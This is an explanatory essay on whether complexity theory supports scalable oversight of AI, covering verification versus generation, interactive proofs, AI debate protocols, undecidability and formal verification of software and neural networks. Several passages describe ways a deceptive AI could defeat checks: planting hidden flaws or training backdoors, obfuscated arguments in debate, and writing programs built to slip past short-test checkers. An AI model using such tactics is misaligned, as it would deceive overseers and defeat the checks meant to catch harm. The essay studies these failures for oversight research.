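Nobody had built a quantum computer large enough to do this by December 2026, but one may be getting closer. Google has urged people to prepare for one by 2029. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a paper of 23 November 2026 in which AI-assisted optimisation reduced the estimated resources needed for a quantum attack on RSA. AI can therefore threaten RSA indirectly, by reducing the resources a known attack needs, even if it never finds a fast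 factoring method for ordinary computers.

Shor's algorithm relies on a kind of pattern that NP-complete problems are not known to have. That leaves Grover's method, which takes exponential time. Nobody has proved that quantum computers can't solve these problems quickly. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since a quantum computer can do anything an ordinary one can with at most a polynomial slowdown.

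## Does P versus NP show that checking an AI's work is easier than doing it?

The prime factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to check. Some AI researchers hope that a similar gap will let people supervise machines more capable than themselves. A person who could never design a new drug might still be able to tell whether a machine had designed a good one.

In 2022, Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published that year, he listed "evaluation is easier than generation" among his reasons. His first evidence for this claim was that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP.

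The belief that P ≠ NP gives less support than it seems to for the claim that checking an AI's work is easier than doing it. Whether or not P = NP, solutions to NP problems can be checked quickly. P ≠ NP would add only that some of these problems are hard to solve, for the AI as well as for its supervisors. It would not establish which of the jobs people want to give an AI are in NP.

### The everyday evidence

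Leike argues mostly from examples rather than mathematics. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. His most measurable example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. That is better than chance, but not hugely so. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, because both would reject most of them.

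Leike also gives exceptions. Nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, because buyers would need a laboratory to find out. A malicious AI could put a flaw where nobody would look. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a hidden weakness in the resulting model. A reviewer who doesn't know this would see nothing wrong with the training code.

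Leike's plan was for AI systems to do alignment research and for people to check it, so it depends on that research being easier to check than to do. He argued that it is in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critical post, accepts that he might be right but says such research is difficult to evaluate at present.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that checking work is easier than doing it. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP shows at most that checking is easier than solving for those problems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who, as Wentworth reads him, thinks checking is easy in general. If Christiano is right, people can delegate almost any work to contractors or AIs.

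Defenders of the principle answer that a supervisor can reject work that is hard to check. If nobody can tell whether a program is safe, the supervisor can ask for a simpler one. People can also use one AI to check another. Finding a security hole may take weeks, but once an AI has pointed it out, a programmer can usually confirm it quickly. This reply is good but incomplete, because when the AI stops finding holes, the supervisor still doesn't know whether any are left.

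### What a certificate covers

An AI can prove that a delivery route shorter than 500 km exists by producing one. If it claims that its bridge design has no dangerous flaw, a single such flaw would disprove the claim, but it's much less clear what the AI could produce to prove it.

If people can quickly recognise a flaw once they see it, then "this design has no flaw" is a coNP claim, like "no shorter tour of Sweden exists". Most theorists expect that some true coNP claims have no short proof that can be checked quickly.

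Testing cannot practically show that a program adds every pair of 64-bit numbers correctly, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs. One wrong sum is a certificate that the program is faulty, but a trillion correct sums leave almost every pair untested. If someone has made the program fail on a single secret pair, random testing will almost certainly never find that pair.

Particular programs can still have short proofs of correctness, and a supervisor can insist on one. Such a proof requires a precise definition of "correct", which exists for addition but not for most of what people would ask of an advanced AI. The question "Is this a good education policy?" is not in NP or coNP, because nobody has written down a test for it that a computer could run.

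AI assistance makes reviewers better at finding flaws. Leike cites an OpenAI experiment in which people who read a model's criticisms found 50% more flaws than people working alone. At that rate, a reviewer who would have found four flaws finds six. This is useful, but the reviewer still doesn't know whether the work contains six flaws or sixty.

### When making is easier than checking

Checking work can be harder than doing it. For example, one person can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two 309-digit primes. If a second person sees only the product, no published method can determine in a reasonable time whether it has two prime factors or three. Even with small numbers, it takes some work to see that 8,633 has two (89 and 97) and 9,367 has three (17, 19 and 29).

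The difficulty disappears if the first person hands over the primes. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that checking the factors takes a split second even for two 1,000-digit primes. So this problem has short certificates, but the checker has to receive one. (Programs are a more extreme case. It is easy to write one that stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will.)

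The example differs from the definitions of P and NP, in which the solver is given a number and has to answer a question about it. Under those definitions, checking an answer is never harder than finding it, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. In the example, the first person chose the number, just as an AI that writes code or draws up a plan chooses what it hands over.

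Supervisors should therefore ask for the evidence along with the work. This also protects against some kinds of cheating, since a supplier who secretly multiplied three primes cannot produce two primes whose product is the same number.

### A proof that almost nobody could read

Even in mathematics, which should be the best case for easy checking, an expert can struggle to follow a proof that a computer can check. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard approximate solutions are to find, with a version in Lean so that a computer could check every step. In text messages that Aaronson published the next day, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, called the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. She had to ask OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what the central construction was supposed to achieve, and it pieced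 the answer together from claims throughout the paper.

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid even if nobody understands it. The hopeful argument is correct to this extent, and the Unique Games proof is an impressive example.

Lean can't check that the formal statement is the one people meant. In the theorem as Xie gives it, each variable takes its value from a set that stays the same however long the 3-SAT formula is. If the Lean statement had let that set grow with the formula, the theorem would have been weaker, and Lean would still have accepted a proof of it. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions to rule this out. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its own proof that VP ≠ VNP, according to Eurasia Review.

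Understanding the proof took longer. Moshkovitz spent most of the next few weeks on it, working with GPT-6 Astra and other leading experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. By 30 October she had given two talks on the proof, and her abstract for a third, which Aaronson posted, offers other theorists a "mental map" of the argument. She also found ideas in the proof that are interesting in their own right, including a simple quadratic formula that behaves like a linear one. Checking the proof by computer would not by itself have shown that these ideas might be useful elsewhere.

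People can vouch for a theorem without this kind of understanding. In November 2026 a committee of five physicists approved OpenAI's proof that Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. The physicists did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

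A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's acceptance of it didn't show whether the submitted argument was correct.

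They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one point the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean code proves a weaker bound that needs five. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger bound can't rely on the Lean code to verify it.

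Many of OpenAI's results have no Lean version. Aaronson notes that one claim in the October release, about the Hodge conjecture, has been retracted because of a sign error.

### Checking by asking questions

A checker who can ask questions can confirm more claims than a checker who only reads a certificate. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker who has only polynomial time but can make random choices. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the checker. If it is false, any prover has at most a small probability of convincing the checker.

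IP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have interactive proofs. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE, building on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. A prover can therefore convince a fast checker that a player can force a win in an n × n board game with a limited number of moves, or that no assignment satisfies a formula.

The formula "x or y" illustrates the main idea, the sum-check protocol. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula holds and 0 when it doesn't. Adding its values over the four possible assignments gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With 100 variables the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, so the checker needs to confirm the total without adding every term.

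1. The prover claims that the total is 3. It adds up the expression for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as it is, and sends the result, x + 1. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5, for which x + 1 is 6. The prover now sends the original expression with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. The checker tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 5 and 1, and confirms that they add up to 6.
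3. The checker picks a random number for y, say 7, for which 5 − 4y is −23. It then works out the original expression for x = 5 and y = 7. This is 5 + 7 − 35, which is also −23, so the checker accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4. The true expression, x + 1, would reveal the lie, so the prover has to send something else, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two cross at x = 0. At x = 5 the false line gives 11 instead of 6, so the prover has to lie again in the next step. In the last step the checker calculates the value itself and will almost certainly detect the lie. If the checker picks each number at random from a thousand possibilities, the prover succeeds at most 0.2% of the time.

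For a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the protocol takes 100 rounds. With numbers chosen from about 10¹⁸ possibilities, a dishonest prover succeeds less than once in 10 trillion attempts. A confirmed total of 0 means that no assignment satisfies the formula. This is a coNP claim, and such claims probably don't have short certificates in general.

The protocol is hard to apply to human judgement because of its last step, where the checker evaluated the formula at x = 5, a value that is neither true nor false. We can do this with an algebraic expression, but we can't ask a manager how good a plan would be if the truth value of "we hire Eve" were 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE does not generally hold when the computation can consult a black box, which is how they model human judgement.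 *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for such computations, but most research on supervising AI adds a second prover.

### Two AIs and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems to debate each other. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and each learns to win over a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

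One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. Bob asks her to split the total between the numbers up to 50 and the numbers above 50. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of her figures is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong figure. They repeat this, and after at most seven rounds Alice is making a false claim about a single number, such as that 99 is prime. The judge only has to check some additions and that one number. For all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take about 100 rounds.

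Irving and colleagues use the same idea to compare debate with complexity classes, replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Without help, this judge can answer questions in P. If one AI can present evidence, the judge can also answer questions in NP. If two AIs can reply to each other for polynomially many rounds, and both play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. For example, the judge can decide who should win a board game with a limited number of moves by having the AIs play it, then checking that they followed the rules and what the score was.

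This theorem relies on several idealisations:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss the best move. No real AI can solve every problem in PSPACE.
- The judge is always right about the small question at the end, and nothing in the debate can mislead it.
- Someone can state the question precisely enough for an algorithm to judge the last step.

Training would also have to produce debaters that play close to perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and say that extensive testing is needed to find out whether debate works with people.

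### Debaters with limited computing power

The first idealisation hides a serious problem. Suppose x is the product of two 309-digit primes and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can run a fast test and be confident that she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor x. If he guesses, he has to guess correctly about 309 times in a row. Alice therefore wins the debate, even though both of them know that x is not prime.

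Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person could check. Bob points to a faulty step, and the judge looks only at that one. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If a computation takes T steps and S units of memory, the judge needs about S × log T steps. For a million steps and 1,000 units of memory, that is about 20,000 steps. The number of questions a human has to answer stays the same however long the computation is. But the method works only if the AI can write out a complete argument that people could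 check in principle, which might be impractical for a large piece of software.

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, lets Alice go back to breaking up a claim without writing everything out. Bob gives each part a probability of being true, so he no longer has to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a part and say whether his figure is too high or too low. They break up that part in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left. Suppose one of Alice's ten parts is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't reliably show that any of these figures is wrong, so hiding the flaw gains her almost nothing.

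Honest arguments can lose under these rules if they are fragile. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies support it still holds even if a fifth of those studies are worthless, but a chain of ten steps fails if any step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure fragility with a number ρ, which is 4 for the drug example and 10 for the chain. If an argument has d levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With five levels, that is about 1 in 4,000 for arguments like the drug example but only one in a million for chains, which would be a very weak signal for training.

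The computation Bob needs also grows steeply with q, the number of parts at each level, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is ten.

The protocol is designed to fail safely. It may reject a correct argument if it is fragile, but Bob can win on average against false arguments, fragile or not. The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version because of how it defined fragility, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

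### Experiments with real judges

The original debate paper included a small experiment on handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two AIs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. The debaters could select misleading pixels but not fake them, so this judge was better protected from lies than a person reading an argument would be.

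Studies with human judges have had mixed results. Two studies used the same reading-comprehension questions, and debate helped the judges in only one of them. In that study, from 2023, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists possible reasons why the results differed. The debates in the 2023 study were longer, and the judges could ask questions but could not read any of the story.

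*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' accuracy before and after a debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61%. If debate had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, so the sample was probably small. The paper also describes the benefit as carrying over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

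After the debate, the human judges in that study were still wrong about 42% of the time, whereas the PSPACE theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. The lack of improvement among weaker AI judges also matters, because Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the human's verdict in most debates. They expected human time to be too expensive for judging every one.

The theorem and many of the experiments also concern different kinds of weakness. A judge who can't read the story lacks information, which a debater can supply by quoting a sentence. The judge in the theorem may have the whole question but lacks the time to work out the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to this. On tasks with answers that researchers can verify, it found that debate helped a weaker judge recognise correct answers better than hearing from one adviser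 or seeing the answer alone. The paper notes that earlier work on mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains over a single adviser. It also warns that such comparisons can make debate look better than it is if the adviser has to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

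## Does the halting problem show that a powerful AI cannot be proved safe?

Checking an AI's answers one at a time gives no guarantee about the next one. A proof that the AI will never cause harm would give such a guarantee, but some researchers argue that no such proof is possible. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable". These arguments draw on the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve because none can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But people can still prove things about particular programs, and have done so for some large ones.

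### Undecidable problems and expensive ones

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. A problem can take a very long time to solve and still be decidable. For example, working out who wins at chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the number of moves, takes exponential time, but a program that runs for long enough always gives the right answer.

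Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable. His argument resembles the one about Contrary, the program used to separate P from EXP, but without a time limit. Suppose a program called Halts always correctly determines whether a given program stops on a given input. We can then write a program called Stubborn, which takes the text of any program M and does the following.

1. Use Halts to find out whether M would stop if its input were its own text.
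2. If it would, run for ever.
3. If it would not, stop.

When Stubborn is given its own text, it runs for ever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run for ever. Halts is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A computer with m bits of memory and no new input either stops within 2^m steps or never stops, for the same reason that PSPACE lies inside EXP. The halting problem is therefore decidable for real computers, but with 8 gigabytes of memory, the limit of 2^m steps is a number with about 19 billion digits. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that a checker that is always right can't do much better than this on the worst programs.

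### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof is short. Suppose that a program that runs for ever without any output lacks the property, and that a program Q has it. To find out whether M stops on input w, write a new program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then does whatever Q does. The new program has the property exactly when M stops on w, so an algorithm for the property would solve the halting problem. (If the program that runs for ever has the property, use a Q that lacks it.)

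The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains a particular instruction.

### Why no procedure can detect every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They argue that containing a superintelligence would require a procedure, called Harm, that could determine for any program and input whether running the program would harm people. They prove that no such procedure exists.

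1. Take any program T and input I. T only calculates, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then carries out HarmHumans, a routine that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof correctly shows that every procedure for detecting harm gives a wrong answer or no answer for some program, but not that any particular AI is such a program.

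Alfonseca and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate every other program. They write that predicting what it will do therefore means predicting what every program will do. But an ordinary laptop can also simulate every other program, up to the limits of its memory, and so can a person with pencil and paper, as Alfonseca and colleagues note, quoting Turing.

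*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no algorithm can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. It adds that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs.

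However, some particular programs are very hard to judge. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that tests the even numbers in turn and opens a safe if it finds an exception. The program is a few lines long, but proving that it never opens the safe means proving the conjecture, which was still unresolved in November 2026.

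### Software that people have proved correct

Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software is correct, because they think it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But by 2021 people had already verified much more general software.

One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a computer-checked proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires. They report that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, although people have found defects in the unverified parts.

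Another is CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, its developers proved that whenever the compiler produces code from any source program without reporting an error, that code behaves as the source program allows. The seL4 page quotes a study that used random programs to test C compilers. The study found wrong translations in every compiler it tested except the 2011 development version of CompCert, which it tested for six processor-years.

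seL4 also answers the assumption about simulating every program. For some versions of the kernel, its developers have proved that an application cannot change another's data without permission. The proof covers every possible application, including ones that nobody could analyse. A system can therefore run arbitrary programs and still have a provable safety property, if the property depends only on the walls around those programs. This is less reassuring for an AI that has to act outside the walls to be useful.

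The main obstacle to such proofs has been the human effort they require. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, and CompCert three person-years and 42,000 lines. AI is now reducing that effort. Proving a single lemma in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that share memory, can take an expert days. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that a general coding agent proved all 4,257 of them.

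In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. Xv6 was not designed to be easy to verify. They found 11 bugs in it during the work. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. It shows that the kernel never does certain wrong things, but not that it always makes progress.

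### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

The theorems of Turing and Rice rule out a checker that always answers, is always right and accepts every program as input. A checker that may answer "unknown" can still be useful. Linux has one for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside its kernel. It admits only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

A very simple checker of this kind would reject any program whose text contains HarmHumans. It would stop every version of HaltHarm, including the harmless ones, in which T never stops. The checker works only if harm requires that instruction, as it does in the proof. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any checker must have an error rate above zero, but all of these errors can be rejections of harmless programs.

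Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that never approves an unsafe program will also fail to approve some safe ones. If the checker's rules take n bits to write, at least one of those safe programs is about n bits long. With a longer set of rules, a checker can approve more safe programs, but never all of them.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions to find out how often hard cases come up by chance. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test that covered the first eight steps missed 30%, while one that covered 128 steps missed none. But when Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat particular checkers, every checker that ran a program for less than its full time limit failed.

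An AI could deliberately write one of these programs to get harmful code past a checker. That is a good reason not to rely on short tests. It is less of a problem for a checker that rejects whatever it can't prove safe, because that checker would reject the harmful program too.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a stronger version of the pessimistic argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that people may be able to verify a fixed system. But a general AI might rewrite itself, and he proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

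The theorem again concerns every possible way of rewriting a system, but engineers could build an AI that installs a new version only if a small, fixed program has checked a proof that the version is safe. Such an AI could change many times and remain safe. It would have to reject safe improvements that have no such proof, which Gumbau Mezquita counts as a loss of generality. How much it would lose in practice is an open question.

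### Where proof runs out

The Busy Beaver numbers show how small a program can be and still be too hard for mathematicians to analyze. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting, when started on a blank tape.

Anyone who knew BB(n) could solve the halting problem for all these machines by running each one for BB(n) steps, because any machine still running after that will never stop. So no algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n, but mathematicians can still find individual values. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that the exact values were known only for n below 5. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, announced a proof of the next value in *BB(5) = 47,176,870*. The proof deals with about 180 million machines, and a laptop can check it in about 10 hours.

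For larger n, the usual axioms of mathematics are not enough. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a machine with 7,910 states. If those axioms are consistent, they cannot be used to prove that the machine runs for ever. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists smaller machines with this property that others have found. By August 2025 the record was 432 states. In October 2026 it fell to 335, 254, 230 and then 215 within eleven days, with AI models helping to find the machines or to write formal proofs about them. Elliot Glazer produced the 230-state machine with help from ChatGPT.

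The recent machines search through every possible proof from the axioms of set theory and stop if they find a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the search never ends. If the axioms could prove the value of BB(230), they could also prove that Glazer's machine never stops, because it is still running after that many steps. They would then prove their own consistency, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent axioms of this kind can do that.

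The rules of a 215-state machine fit into about 540 bytes. If we add an instruction to open a vault when the machine stops, the result is a program that is safe but cannot be proved safe in standard mathematics, assuming its axioms are consistent. But people had to work hard to build these machines, and there is no reason to expect a program designed for an ordinary purpose to behave like one.

### Why neural networks are harder

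A single pass through a neural network always stops, so the halting problem does not apply to it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that one could in principle check every input. An agent that runs a network repeatedly might never stop, but a limit on the number of steps would guarantee that it does. The obstacles to proving an AI safe are more practical.

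One obstacle to such a proof is that nobody has a formal definition of harm. Melo and colleagues suggest passing each output through a judge, a program that either approves it or replaces it with a harmless default. It is then easy to prove that the system never produces anything the judge rejects, but this guarantees safety only if the judge rejects everything harmful. A program can recognise the formula of a known poison, but it is much harder to write one that recognises harmful advice, since the harm may depend on who follows the advice and why.

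A proof about an AI's effects also needs a model of the world, which may be wrong. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs, including that the hardware works and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. The proof that secrets don't leak does not cover leaks through timing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the Lean software it ran on. A proof that an AI never harms anyone would need a model of people as well as computers.

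The size of modern networks is a further obstacle. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸⁷ possible prompts of 17 tokens, far too many to check one at a time. Verification programs therefore check many inputs at once, often by calculating the range of values each artificial neuron can take. This can lose information. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the ranges calculates that the result lies between −1 and 1. It therefore can't verify that the result never exceeds 0.5, and returns "unknown".

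Exact methods exist for networks whose neurons output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are on (positive), the network is linear and easy to analyse, but 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues found a way to skip most of these combinations and proved safety properties of networks of that size, with five inputs each, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

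Later programs can handle larger networks by proving less about them. In 2022 an annual verification competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the task was to show that small changes to particular pictures would not change their labels. Such a proof does not cover any other picture, and even small language models have billions of parameters.

### Do people escape these limits?

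Some philosophers and scientists make the opposite mistake and argue that these theorems limit machines but not people. J. R. Lucas argued this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two later books. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose accepts that thinking may be a computational process in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out.

Gödel showed how to construct, for any suitable set of axioms F, a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, F does not prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that a person can see that G is true, while a machine limited to F cannot prove it. He concluded that no machine can equal a human mind, because the same argument works for every such F.

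The standard reply is that people can see only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that F is consistent. Nobody could tell this by inspecting a set of axioms complicated enough to match everything a human mathematician can do. Experts have been wrong about much simpler sets. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

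The 215-state machine is a good test of whether people have special insight. Most mathematicians believe that it runs for ever because they believe that set theory is consistent. A computer that takes the consistency of set theory as an extra axiom can prove the same thing, and neither can reach that conclusion without the assumption.

People also make mistakes and contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to a machine that does the same. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed that Lucas had a similar limit, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't, and this doesn't make them cleverer than him.
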